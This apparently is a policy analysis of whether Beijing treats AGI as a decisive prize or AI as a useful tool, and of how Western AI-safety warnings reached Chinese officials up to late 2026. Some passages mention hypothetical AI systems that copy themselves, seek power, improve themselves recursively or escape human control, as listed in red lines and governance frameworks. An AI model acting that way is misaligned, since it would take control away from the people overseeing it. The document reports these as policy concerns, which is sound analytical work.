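By May 2026 the travel limits had spread to other private AI companies, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, which cites Bloomberg. Top engineers and researchers had to give their passports to their employers. Information Age reports that the authorities chose people by the importance of their work as well as their rank. Bloomberg's sources didn't say how many people this affected.

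The five grades count only what the state says and spends, so they leave out these controls. But the controls are good evidence that officials thought AI researchers valuable, because officials imposed them at the risk of driving researchers away. A researcher who expects to lose her passport may prefer to work somewhere else. Anyone could already download DeepSeek's models, so officials presumably wanted to protect what its engineers knew, such as which experiments had failed and what the company would try next.

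The surrender of passports by DeepSeek's staff is easier to trace to R1 than anything else in the state's response during these eighteen months. The state had been buying from AI companies and investing in them for years, but The Next Web calls this the first publicly reported case of a Chinese AI laboratory's staff surrendering their passports. Before R1, few people abroad would have thought of hiring DeepSeek's staff away.

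## Whether Chinese leaders see AGI as a prize or AI as a useful tool

In September 2026 Sheehan told Thompson that, for China's leaders, AI was "far and away the technology they care the most about". They could care that much because they see AGI as a prize or because they see AI as a useful tool.

Chinese leaders may see AI as a useful tool, like electricity, that raises output wherever people use it. On this view, a country gains most by spreading AI widely, and one that falls a year behind loses some growth but can still catch up.

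China's government may instead see AGI as a prize, a system that gives whoever builds it first an advantage that rivals can never undo. People in Washington call this a "decisive strategic advantage", a phrase Bostrom used in *Superintelligence*. Sheehan cites the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who fears that a Chinese superintelligence could disable America's cyber and nuclear forces and leave the country permanently subservient. Sheehan has doubts about this, and says nuclear security specialists find it very hard to accept.

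Leaders can see AGI as a prize only if they believe that it is possible, that it will come soon and that the winner's lead will last. A leader who expects AGI in forty years might pay for research but has no reason to build a giant data centre for it now. A leader who expects rivals to copy AGI within months might prefer to let another country build it first and then copy it.

| | A government that sees AI as a tool | A government that sees AGI as a prize |
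|---|---|---|
| Says | AI must serve factories, hospitals and schools | China must build AGI first, perhaps by a certain date |
| Funds | Many uses, and the companies that adopt them | The largest training runs, even with no product in sight |
| Concentrates | Little, since computing power is needed in many places | Chips, electricity and the best researchers in one or two projects |
| Gives up | Some speed, for the sake of control and self-reliance | Other uses of the chips, and rules that cause delay |

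A government would call AI strategic, want its own chips and object to American export controls whether it saw AGI as a prize or AI as a useful tool. Much of what Chinese officials say about AI therefore fits either view.

### What *tongyong rengong zhineng* means

In the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng*, *tongyong* means "general" or "in common use", and *rengong zhineng* means "artificial intelligence". DigiChina's translation of the 2017 plan renders the phrase as "common AI". The Star's *AI to drive China's new wave of tech revolution, industrial transformation* (2023) translates it as "artificial general intelligence" in the Politburo's April 2023 statement.

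That statement is the hardest to interpret, because the Politburo used the phrase in only one sentence and didn't define it. In ChinaTalk's staged debate, the believer argues that everybody was talking about AGI that spring, so the leaders must have discussed human-level AI. The sceptic replies that the leaders may have been thinking only of large models such as the one behind ChatGPT.

About two months later the *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, published an article that mentioned the meeting and explained the term. According to the sceptic, the writer contrasted specialised AI with general-purpose AI, which can do several kinds of task, and said the general kind was still in its early stages. Party media often explain new policy phrases this way, so the article is the best public guide to how officials were supposed to understand the term. The writer may have simplified the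 idea for a wide readership, but the statement is still poor evidence that the Politburo had begun to believe in AGI.

Later explanations of the term came closer to AGI. In 2025 an article on Huanqiu defined it as a system that learns efficiently and can set and complete its own tasks in a complex, changing environment. The writer said large models had laid the foundation for such a system, so the term evidently referred to something that did not exist yet. In an interview also carried by Huanqiu, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said the term usually means a tool that approaches or reaches human intelligence. He distinguished it from superintelligence, which would surpass people in every respect and be very hard to control.

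The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 is the best evidence that the official meaning of *tongyong rengong zhineng* has changed. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes a line from the plan asking researchers to "explore pathways toward" *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The plan's next sentence uses a different term, *tongyong da moxing* (通用大模型), for general-purpose large models. China already had plenty of those and didn't need to look for a path to them, so the planners probably meant AGI by the first term.

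Even so, Chinese leaders may not have seen AGI as a prize. Zeng called it a tool, and a government could want human-level AI for the same reasons it wants better robots.

### The case that Beijing is pursuing AGI

Writing for the Jamestown Foundation in October 2025, Johnson argues in detail that AGI has become central to Beijing's strategy. He traces the idea from the 2017 plan's line on mathematical theory, through local programmes that began in 2020, to the State Council's AI Plus opinions. In April 2025, for example, Shanghai invited proposals in five branches of AGI: embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence. Johnson also argues that research on advanced AI and its use across the economy support each other. Officials' enthusiasm for AI in factories is therefore not evidence that they don't want AGI.

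But Johnson often treats any interest in general models as interest in AGI. He says the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark", although the AI Plus targets concern smart devices and agents, and a phone with a good assistant could count toward them. He also argues that Xi's 2018 speech presupposed AGI ambitions "even if the term itself was not used", but almost anything Xi could have said about advanced research would seem to support this reading. Shanghai's five branches look more like a list of promising industries than a plan to build one system first.

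Gao Wen's article in the *People's Daily* of 24 February 2025 matters because he lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018. He also runs Pengcheng Laboratory, a partner of Huawei. ChinaTalk's believer quotes him as saying that AI is moving from "weak" to "strong" and is the "strategic commanding height" in competition between great powers. *Strong AI* often means human-level AI, so these phrases do sound like a race for AGI.

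In the Chinese text of *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* on Laoyaoba, Gao writes that whoever takes the lead in AI will have more say on the international stage, which is far short of permanent dominance. He calls AI a typical general-purpose technology and describes how it will make Chinese factories more productive. His description of AI as a new focus of international competition and a new engine of growth closely follows the 2017 plan. Some repetition was to be expected, because the subtitle presents the article as a study of Xi's statements on AI. Gao also had an interest in making AI sound urgent, since the state supports laboratories like his.

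William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET make a different argument, based on Wuhan. Developers there hope that AI will learn from real factories, services and laboratories instead of unreliable internet text. They expect this experience to help produce AGI, which would improve the same systems further. If the developers are right, putting AI to work is also a way to build AGI, and a policy like AI Plus could serve both aims.

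This would explain why a government that wanted AGI might talk mostly about applications. But the vision is the developers', and a city official can pay for better traffic control without having any opinion about AGI. It would be stronger evidence of the state's interest in AGI if it collected the experience from many cities and used it to train one shared system.

### The case that Beijing mainly wants useful AI

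*China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025) argues that Beijing aims to put AI into use throughout the economy as fast as possible. Rinehart relies on the April 2025 Politburo study session, where Xi talked about China's data, complete range of industries and huge market. Johnson cites the same session for Xi's call to seize the lead in AI. The official Chinese report also gives Johnson some support, because in it Xi says that taking the lead requires breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools. But Xi didn't say the lead would be permanent, or name a system that would secure it.

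Rinehart also repeats a question from Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University: if Xi believed what American laboratories say about AI, wouldn't he find even a small American lead nearly intolerable? China's fairly calm behaviour suggests that he doesn't believe it, or at least not all of it. It could also mean that he sees no good way to close the gap quickly, or thinks American companies will fail to keep their lead.

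ChinaTalk, quoted by Rinehart, reports that some delegates to the annual political meetings called for a national AGI project in 2023, the year Zhu Songchun made his "two bombs, one satellite" proposal. In 2024, most delegates thought AGI was a distant goal with little connection to China's economic problems.

How China uses its chips is stronger evidence than speeches, because chips committed to one data centre are unavailable to another. According to ChinaTalk's sceptic, China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for ten clusters of 100,000. But companies and local governments had spread them over many small clusters, and many stood partly idle. The believer blames American export controls for the lack of large clusters. The controls did affect the quality of the chips, but they don't explain why China scattered the ones it had.

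Local officials caused much of this scattering. DigiChina's *Forum* on the Five-Year Plan describes how they rushed to build data centres to meet targets, often without checking whether anyone needed them or the local grid could power them. Beijing may not have chosen to spread them out, but it would probably have stopped this sooner if it had thought a few large clusters would decide the future.

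Beijing had spread research money thinly before. ChinaTalk's sceptic says the state spent only about $300 million on the AI "megaproject" that followed the 2017 plan, and divided it among dozens of small research projects. Dividing money this way is sensible for supporting a broad field but unlikely to win a race to build AGI.

Sheehan says Americans fit every development into a story about AGI, while Xi sees AI as something that can improve a huge number of industries. This difference explains how China's leaders could rank AI first and still care little about AGI. The AI Plus opinions, which never mention AGI, are consistent with his account.

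Xi's Shanghai speech of July 2026 is also consistent with seeing AI as a useful tool. He compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and said it should become a trusted tool for humanity. He did not use *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the Chinese term for AGI. Someone who draws these comparisons could still feel urgency, because China suffered badly in the nineteenth century at the hands of countries that had industrialised first. But every large economy eventually got steam engines and electricity, so the comparisons don't imply a prize that only one country can win.

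### What changed in 2026

Many Western analysts used to say China was not "AGI-pilled", meaning its leaders and companies did not really believe in AGI. They became less sure in 2026, partly because Chinese models improved so much. The Wire China calls Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 a "shock" to people who thought Chinese laboratories had fallen far behind or weren't trying to build the most advanced models. It blames this mistake on analysts who took Beijing's interest in economic uses of AI as proof that nobody in China had more ambitious goals.

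The criticism is fair, but the two models are better evidence about the companies than about the leadership. A government that sees AI as a tool still wants the best tools it can get, so it would be pleased with both models.

Chinese work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help, is more interesting because many American researchers expect it to lead to AGI. Qian describes a system, built by the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute in 2025, that records how AI agents use their tools and feeds the records back into training. The institute said the system had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 MiniMax said that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. Thompson notes that Chinese researchers are publishing more papers on what they call "L5" AI, which could govern its own improvement.

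The institute described its work in terms of agents and the state's targets for using AI, and didn't mention recursive self-improvement. Qian thinks such laboratories are not hiding anything, because automating programming is useful whatever one believes about AGI. Several Chinese scientists and executives imagine a slower kind of self-improvement, in which a robot predicts what its actions will do, tries them, and learns from the results. This approach suits a country with many factories and too few advanced chips, and gives its leaders less reason to hurry.

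Qian concludes that Beijing is "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". The Five-Year Plan supports this description, since the planners asked researchers to explore AGI but left it out of the plan's summary.

### The security minister's article

If any Chinese leader sees AGI as a prize, one might expect it to be Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, because his ministry watches for foreign threats. In an article published on 13 September 2026 in a magazine run by the CAC, Chen called AI the main arena of global competition in technology and a new field of strategic rivalry between major powers. He quoted an instruction from Xi to keep the initiative in developing and governing AI, and called for the whole-nation system.

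But in the same passage Chen asked for an approach based on applications, as Xi had in 2025. The six dangers in Chen's article are also mostly about what people might do with AI:

- Hostile forces could spread political rumours cheaply with fake videos and automated accounts.
- New models make it much easier to find software flaws and attack computer networks.
- Foreign spies could collect more secrets, and Chinese users could leak them to foreign AI services.
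- Countries with the best models and chips could keep others from catching up.
- Biased or opaque systems could damage public trust, and the law is struggling to keep up.
- AI is changing how armies find targets, make decisions and fight.

Chen describes two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as the start of a new stage in network attacks, in which AI fights AI. This is the closest he comes to treating advanced AI as a prize, because the country with the better model could break into the other's power grid or banks. He similarly warns that whichever army has the better algorithms will hold the initiative on the battlefield. Still, these are advantages in particular kinds of conflict, and a rival could reduce them by fixing its software or building a similar model.

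Chen's six dangers do not include AI escaping human control, though Xi had mentioned loss of control in Shanghai two months earlier. This is partly because Chen's ministry deals with human enemies. Halter (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, argues that the party worries most that AI could weaken its hold on politics. The order of Chen's list supports this, and he calls political rumours made with AI "a direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security" (China Daily, *Minister calls for AI risk control system*, 2026).

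### Whether silence shows disbelief

Chinese leaders rarely mention AGI in public, which could mean either that they don't believe in it or that they see it as a prize and don't want to alarm their rivals. ChinaTalk's believer offers the second explanation for Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's promise not to join unrestrained competition.

A rough calculation shows how much weight to give the omission of AGI from a document like the AI Plus opinions. If a government that saw AGI as a prize would leave it out half the time, and one that saw AI as a tool would leave it out 90 percent of the time, then someone who initially thought the two views equally likely should put the chance that Beijing sees AGI as a prize at 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.9), or about 36 percent. These percentages are invented, but under any plausible choice the omission is real evidence, though far from proof. Finding the same omission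 in several documents adds less evidence than it seems to, because officials copy one another's language.

The official silence on AGI is not complete, either. The Five-Year Plan has a line on it, and state media discuss the subject openly. China Daily's commentary *Superintelligence development* (2026) warns against an arms race and says that countries will have to work together to make superintelligence safe for everybody. The party evidently hasn't banned the topic, so leaders who avoid it are probably not trying to keep a secret.

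Talk of AGI is also weak evidence that China takes it seriously. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian describes a new "AGI Bar" in Shanghai whose owners joke that it is all about bubbles. She suggests asking what people mean by AGI, and whom they mean by China, before asking whether China takes AGI seriously.

### Whether founders speak for the state

Chinese founders' ambitions are better documented than their government's, but they don't show what the government believes. Martin Chorzempa was also describing companies when he told Thompson that some laboratories now discuss recursive self-improvement on calls with investors. Liang Wenfeng set his goal without prompting from the state, and officials who wanted only cheap, useful models would have had good reason to let him pursue it.

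The state's link to DeepSeek became closer in 2026, when the national AI investment fund bought voting shares in the company, whose stated purpose is AGI. But the state also owns parts of many other companies, and Liang controls DeepSeek.

Planners also take ideas from scientists. Qian notes that the Five-Year Plan's call to develop general-purpose and industry-specific models together closely resembles what Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, recommended in 2024 as a path to AGI. Zheng Nanning, who lectured the Politburo in 2025, has his own theory of AGI as a machine that can act in and adapt to the physical and social world. But planners can adopt a scientist's research programme without sharing the scientist's hopes for AGI. Scientists make this easier by presenting AGI research as a contribution to AI Plus, so some officials may be funding the research without caring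 much whether it leads to AGI.

### What would settle the question

The clearest sign that Beijing saw AGI as a prize would be a single state-directed cluster with at least 100,000 advanced chips reserved for training one system. To build it, officials would have to take chips, electricity and engineers away from companies and provinces that wanted them. A government that valued AI mainly for its many uses would have little reason to do this. ChinaTalk likewise says that a sudden concentration of resources, along with a change in what officials say, could show that Beijing's aims had changed.

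A large data centre alone would not show that Chinese leaders are pursuing AGI, because thousands of hospitals and factories could share it. It also matters who uses the chips and for what. In the Five-Year Plan, the government already asks for more central coordination of computing, but mainly to reduce waste. DigiChina's forum reports that planners want more companies to share large public services. By one measure, only about 28 percent of Chinese demand had moved to the cloud, compared with 60 percent in the United States.

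Beijing could have had enough chips for such a project in 2026, since the H200s in Hong Kong would have filled about six clusters of 100,000 chips each. Officials left most of them there, which suggests they did not think AGI was close, though they may have been waiting to build the cluster with Chinese chips. If Chinese factories start making enough good chips and Beijing still divides them among provinces and companies, waiting for Chinese chips will no longer explain the lack of such a project.

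## Western warnings about AI in China: what arrived, through whom, and what it changed

Chinese leaders mostly treat AI as a useful tool, but some now also talk about losing control of it, a risk Western safety advocates had been warning about for years. The warnings reached China through books, scientists, summits and company founders. Few of these warnings visibly changed policy.

| Date | Warning or event | Who carried it | Main audience | Visible effect on policy |
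|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2015 | Chinese edition of *Superintelligence* | A state-owned publisher | General readers | None |
| December 2016 | Hawking's warnings, quoted in a paper on AI 2.0 | Pan Yunhe | Engineers and planners | None |
| March and May 2023 | Two open letters | Zeng Yi, Zhang Yaqin | Researchers and the press | None |
| November 2023 | Bletchley summit | A vice-minister of science | The government | China signed a declaration |
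| March 2024 | Scientists' dialogue in Beijing | Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin and others | Government advisers | Similar ideas in a national framework |
| May and December 2024 | Company commitments | Zhipu, then DeepSeek and others | Companies | Voluntary promises |
| February 2025 | China AI Safety and Development Association | Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and others | Foreign safety institutes | A Chinese counterpart for them |

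### Stephen Hawking and *Superintelligence*

Pan Yunhe, who led the AI 2.0 project behind much of the 2017 plan, knew of Stephen Hawking's warnings by the end of 2016. Pan writes in his December 2016 paper, just after describing AlphaGo's victory, that "several famous scientists" had told newspapers that AI "could spell the end of the human race" and that computers would overtake people within 100 years. Both statements came from Hawking alone, and Pan's sources for them were reports by the BBC in December 2014 and Computerworld in May 2015.

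Pan presents Hawking's remarks as part of the excitement that followed AlphaGo, although Hawking made them at least ten months before the match. Pan doesn't discuss the danger or suggest how to reduce it, and he didn't expect AGI soon. He therefore used a warning he didn't believe as a sign that AI had become a hot subject. This is a mild version of what Karnofsky feared, and probably too mild to have mattered. The two reports are among the paper's 27 references, and the leadership had approved the AI programme before the paper came out.

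In the acknowledgements, Pan thanks "Wen Gao" and "Nanning Zheng", among others, for many conversations. These are almost certainly the Gao Wen and Zheng Nanning who later lectured the Politburo at its two study sessions on AI. Both probably knew of Hawking's warnings too, since Hawking was famous in China, but neither session's official report mentions machines that surpass people.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* reached Chinese bookshops in early 2015, in a translation from the state-owned CITIC Press. This was early enough to influence the State Council's Internet Plus opinions, but their AI item shows no trace of the book. In it, the State Council sought training data and smarter cars, and did not address Bostrom's question of how people could control a machine much cleverer than themselves.

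Hawking also told a technology conference in Beijing by video in April 2017 that AI could be the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. The science ministry was already drafting the 2017 plan, so he can't have inspired it, though he might have prompted its few words on "robot alienation".

### Open letters, Elon Musk and Bletchley

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed it. In May he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American organisation, that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu who runs an AI institute at Tsinghua University, signed the statement too.

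Five weeks after the first letter, the Politburo called for attention to general AI, almost the opposite of the pause it had asked for. The letter may have increased officials' interest in the technology, but they had been responding to ChatGPT and talking about ethical regulation since February, so the Politburo's interest and its request to prevent risks can both be explained without it.

Elon Musk visited Beijing at the end of May 2023 and later said that he had discussed the dangers of AI with senior leaders and told them that a superintelligence could end up running China in the party's place. He also said he understood that China would start regulating AI, but the CAC had already approved its generative AI rules a week before he arrived. His argument may still have made an impression, because it appealed to the party's interest in staying in power, but the only evidence for this is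 Musk's own account.

In November 2023 Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science, represented China at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. China, 27 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The declaration was not binding, but it is the clearest case of the Chinese government endorsing a Western warning in writing. China did not get the idea of keeping AI under human control from the summit, because Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative had called for it two weeks earlier. Chinese diplomats may still have written the initiative with the summit in mind.

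### The scientists' dialogues

Some Chinese scientists worked directly with Western safety advocates, in addition to signing statements. The International Dialogues on AI Safety began near Oxford in October 2023 and moved to Beijing in March 2024. Participants included the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Zhang Yaqin, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, who had won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. In Beijing they agreed on "red lines" for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, or try to increase its own power.

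Very similar ideas appeared in an official Chinese document six months later. In September 2024 China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, which works under the CAC's guidance, published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Its list of dangers from future AI included systems that copy themselves, seek power and try to take control from people. The idea of a self-copying program is distinctive, and an official worried about fraud or rumours would be unlikely to think of it without help. It most likely came from Western safety research, though the drafters could have read that research themselves rather than heard about it from the scientists in the dialogues.

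In the meantime, at its plenum in July 2024, the party's Central Committee had called for a system to supervise AI *anquan* (安全), a word that means both safety and security. The call appears in a passage on public safety, which also covers food, medicines and accidents at work. It came from a much higher authority than a standards committee, but is harder to connect with any warning from abroad. Censors, the police and people worried about superintelligence could all have supported it. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who took part in the dialogues, had also chaired a government committee on AI governance, so the advocates' ideas could plausibly have reached the drafters through him, but no public document shows that they did.

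### Company promises and a Chinese safety association

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish limits on the risks they would accept, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep it within those limits. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them. That December, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a separate set of AI Safety Commitments, organised by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to create safety teams and test their models for dangers, as Western companies had done. Such promises are easy to make, and the dangers of AGI never came up in Liang Wenfeng's long meeting with investors in 2026, which suggests that safety was not central to DeepSeek's plans.

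The China AI Safety and Development Association appeared in February 2025, at the time of the Paris AI summit. Britain and the United States had set up government safety institutes after Bletchley, and foreign officials wanted a Chinese body to talk to. The association links universities and laboratories and has prominent supporters, including Yao and Xue. It would probably not exist without the Western institutes, so it is good evidence of Western influence on how China organises safety work. But it has no power over companies or ministries, and its Chinese name puts development before safety.

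### The first calls for a slowdown in 2026

In June and July 2026, Sam Altman, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies said that safety might require slower development. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found that mainstream Chinese media gave these calls some coverage, but that they prompted no official statement or major policy debate. If such warnings easily convinced Beijing that AI was worth racing for, one might have expected more interest in these, which came from the people building the most advanced models.

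Chinese commentators were already suspicious of American talk about safety. In June the US government had temporarily stopped foreigners from using two Anthropic models, and OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6. On 8 July, *正听丨谁才是全球AI领域的“超级反派”？* ("Who is the real 'supervillain' of global AI?"; Hu Dingkun, 2026), a commentary for Science and Technology Daily, described these limits as a way to keep the best tools for Americans. It criticized the US government, not the people calling for a slowdown.

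### Who said "fear-mongering" and who said "Cold War script"

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He asked AI companies to slow down, and Washington to tighten chip controls on China and stop Chinese companies from "distilling" American models (training their own models on the American models' answers). Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) counts twelve mentions of China in the essay and quotes Amodei's prediction that these measures would widen America's lead over the next three to five years, the period "when AI becomes geopolitically most important".

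Chinese institutions replied within days, and news reports have mixed up who said what.

| Date in September | Speaker | Phrase | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Commerce Ministry | "technological hegemony" | American accusations about distillation |
| 13 | Global Times commentary | "Cold War script" | Amodei's essay |
| 14 | Guo Jiakun, Foreign Ministry | "fear-mongering" | A reporter's question about the calls to slow down |
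| 15 | Guo Jiakun, Foreign Ministry | "loss of control" | A follow-up question |

The Commerce Ministry used its phrase three days before Amodei published his essay, as Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) shows. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) is therefore wrong to present the phrase as a reply to the essay. "Cold War script" comes from a Global Times commentary, which Beijing Daily reprinted in *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026). Reuters translated the term as "Cold War playbook". The Global Times is a party newspaper known for its nationalism, so its phrases are not necessarily the government's.

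The Foreign Ministry was milder. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) uses the English word "fear-mongering". Guancha's *事关AI风险，中方再回应* (2026) reproduces the Chinese text, in which Guo spoke of people spreading "threat narratives" (*weixie xushi*, 威胁叙事). The reporter had asked about both the calls to slow down and Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger the United States, so Guo could have meant the supposed threat from China, the threat from AI, or both.

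On 15 September he answered another question at greater length, repeating Xi's line from Shanghai about preventing loss of control and adding that a few countries or companies could hardly find a workable solution by themselves. He objected to American companies and officials setting the rules, and expressed no view on whether AI development should slow down.

### A framework published two days after the essay

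Guo pointed to the third version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee had released the day before. The timing was almost certainly a coincidence, though it looks like a response to Amodei. The committee had published earlier versions in 2024 and 2025, and it released this one at the opening of an annual cybersecurity week, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

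The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) expresses a concern close to the advocates' main fear. The committee writes that AI already shows signs of recursively improving itself, which speeds up its own progress, and urges vigilance about whether its speed and direction will go beyond human prediction and control. One of the framework's five principles covers preventing loss of control. Yet the committee also calls promoting innovation and development the "first priority", and the framework is guidance, not law. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng says that regulators can still measure companies against it.

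Wen attributes the new version to what AI can now do. Since late 2025, he says, models have moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and agents can cause harm outside the computer. On this account, officials had their own reason to worry about control, independent of Amodei or any other Western advocate. But Western writing about AI risk has long discussed recursive self-improvement, so the language is probably still partly borrowed.

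### Why September was different from June

In September the Foreign Ministry commented within two days, after a summer of official silence. The obvious difference is that Amodei had combined his warning with proposals to hold China back. Sheehan and Zhuang found that the official criticism was overwhelmingly about how Amodei and others talk about China, with little about slowing down.

There were other differences, though. Altman and Musk both endorsed the essay, which made it bigger news, and Guo spoke because a Reuters reporter asked him to. Relations were also worse than in July. On 8 September American security agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. The Chinese government might have reacted sharply to almost any American statement about AI that week. Even so, the replies attack the chip controls and the claim that China is a threat, which suggests the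 proposals provoked Beijing more than the warning did.

### Scepticism short of rejection

Several Chinese experts thought Amodei was exaggerating how powerful AI is. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who used to work with him, told Global Times that companies have strong incentives to make AI seem more powerful, mysterious and dangerous than it is. Liu argued that once a government believes AI will decide the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" and its valuation rises. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua thought Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheap Chinese models.

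This is the reverse of an attention hazard, because an official who agrees with Liu will treat a warning as advertising and come away less convinced that AI is powerful. In another Global Times report, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua predicts that no company will slow down, since each wants only its competitors to do so. The newspaper chose experts who agreed with its commentary, so their views may not be typical.

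Sheehan and Zhuang looked at a wider range of people and found scepticism more often than rejection. Much of the coverage in China's technology and business press was factual. Many specialists doubted Amodei's motives or thought his plan unworkable, as many Americans did. Some influential people in Chinese AI policy said in conversation that they were increasingly worried about the most advanced models and interested in slowing down as one possible response. People willing to talk to American researchers may be unusually open to such ideas, but the conversations show that the official replies don't represent everyone with influence.

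Some Chinese worry about AI originates within China. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) describes a growing group of sceptics in the media, universities and policy circles who are concerned about wasted money, exaggerated promises and lost jobs as well as safety. They remain a minority. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) found high levels of optimism among policymakers and the public.

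### Talks between the two governments

American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. Trump and Xi agreed to a new government dialogue after their summit in May 2026. On 9 September, the Commerce Ministry reaffirmed this agreement and said China wanted "constructive and professional discussions", in the same statement in which it threatened countermeasures over distillation.

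The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that the two sides were planning to discuss the safety of the most advanced AI in mid-September, and that the subject could come up when Trump and Xi met on 24 September. The Foreign Ministry therefore criticised "threat narratives" in about the same week that Chinese officials were due to discuss a shared threat. Beijing seems to have been willing to discuss the danger with another government while rejecting an American executive's plan to address it. It may also have wanted concessions on chips, so its willingness to talk doesn't show how seriously it took the danger.

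### Gao Wen in Hong Kong

On 2 December 2026 Gao Wen told a forum in Hong Kong that "Development is paramount" and that China shouldn't restrict AI "simply because of one concern or another". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), relaying a South China Morning Post report, describes this as a rebuke to Amodei and Altman, who had published new essays about the pace of AI two days earlier. The official report on the forum, *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (Xie, 2026), doesn't mention Gao's remark. It quotes a university chairman as saying that the question had moved from what AI can do to what it should do.

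Despite his slogan, Gao accepted restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design or change their own objectives. These are the systems that worry safety advocates most, so he disagreed with Amodei mainly about how many other systems to slow down. Another speaker, Gong Ke, wanted to treat AI like civil aviation, with strict safety requirements and freedom to innovate. Xue Lan, who moderated the discussion, warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set.

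In 2016 Pan thanked Gao for his help with a paper that put superhuman general intelligence at least 60 years away. Ten years later Gao was discussing which systems that change themselves should be restricted. The conversation among China's senior AI scientists had changed, but progress in AI would have changed it even without Western warnings.

### What the warnings changed

Western warnings could have made Chinese leaders more interested in AI as a source of power, more concerned about its risks, or more suspicious of American motives.

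There is little sign that the warnings increased strategic interest. Singer and Sheehan date the top leaders' close attention to AI from 2017, and Pan's use of Hawking comes closest to an example from that period. American officials who talk about winning are more likely to have had this effect. Hu Xijin (2026), a former editor of the Global Times, published a commentary on 9 September, *美方是真急了，拿出要在AI领域“拼命”的那股邪劲*, whose title says that the Americans are really panicking. He quoted the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that there would be no tomorrow if China won in AI. He also cited a report by the think tank CNAS that, by his account, proposed considering military strikes on Chinese data centres if China was about to reach AGI first. Neither Bessent nor CNAS was asking anybody to slow down. Hu concluded that America had bet enormously on AI and that China must prepare to retaliate.

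There is better evidence that the warnings increased concern about risk. Chinese scientists signed the letters, helped write the red lines and supported a safety association, and the ideas then appeared in official frameworks. The effect on policy was modest, since these frameworks are voluntary and put development first. Better Chinese models, the arrival of AI agents and the party's dislike of anything it can't control would also have made officials more concerned about risk. Western advocates probably gave them vocabulary and arguments sooner than they would have found their own.

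The effect of the warnings that is easiest to document is Chinese suspicion of American motives, though the warnings only partly caused it. That suspicion was already strong after years of chip controls, and the harshest Chinese criticism came when Amodei asked for more controls. When advocates combine a warning with a plan to keep China behind, they make it easy for Beijing to dismiss both.

### What closed party discussions could hide

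All this evidence comes from public statements, and Chinese leaders discuss most important matters in private. Outsiders know about the robot briefing Xi read in 2014 only because he mentioned it. Henry Kissinger, who had been warning publicly about AI for years, met Xi in July 2023. The published account was about US-China relations, so outsiders can't tell whether they also discussed AI.

The public record also probably overstates officials' concern about safety and understates any strategic interest that a warning has aroused, because officials have reasons to reassure foreigners and to hide that interest.

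If China's government secretly believed that the next few years would decide everything, that belief should eventually affect what it does with its chips. Yet most of the H200s were still in Hong Kong almost two months after Amodei published his essay arguing that the next three to five years would matter most.
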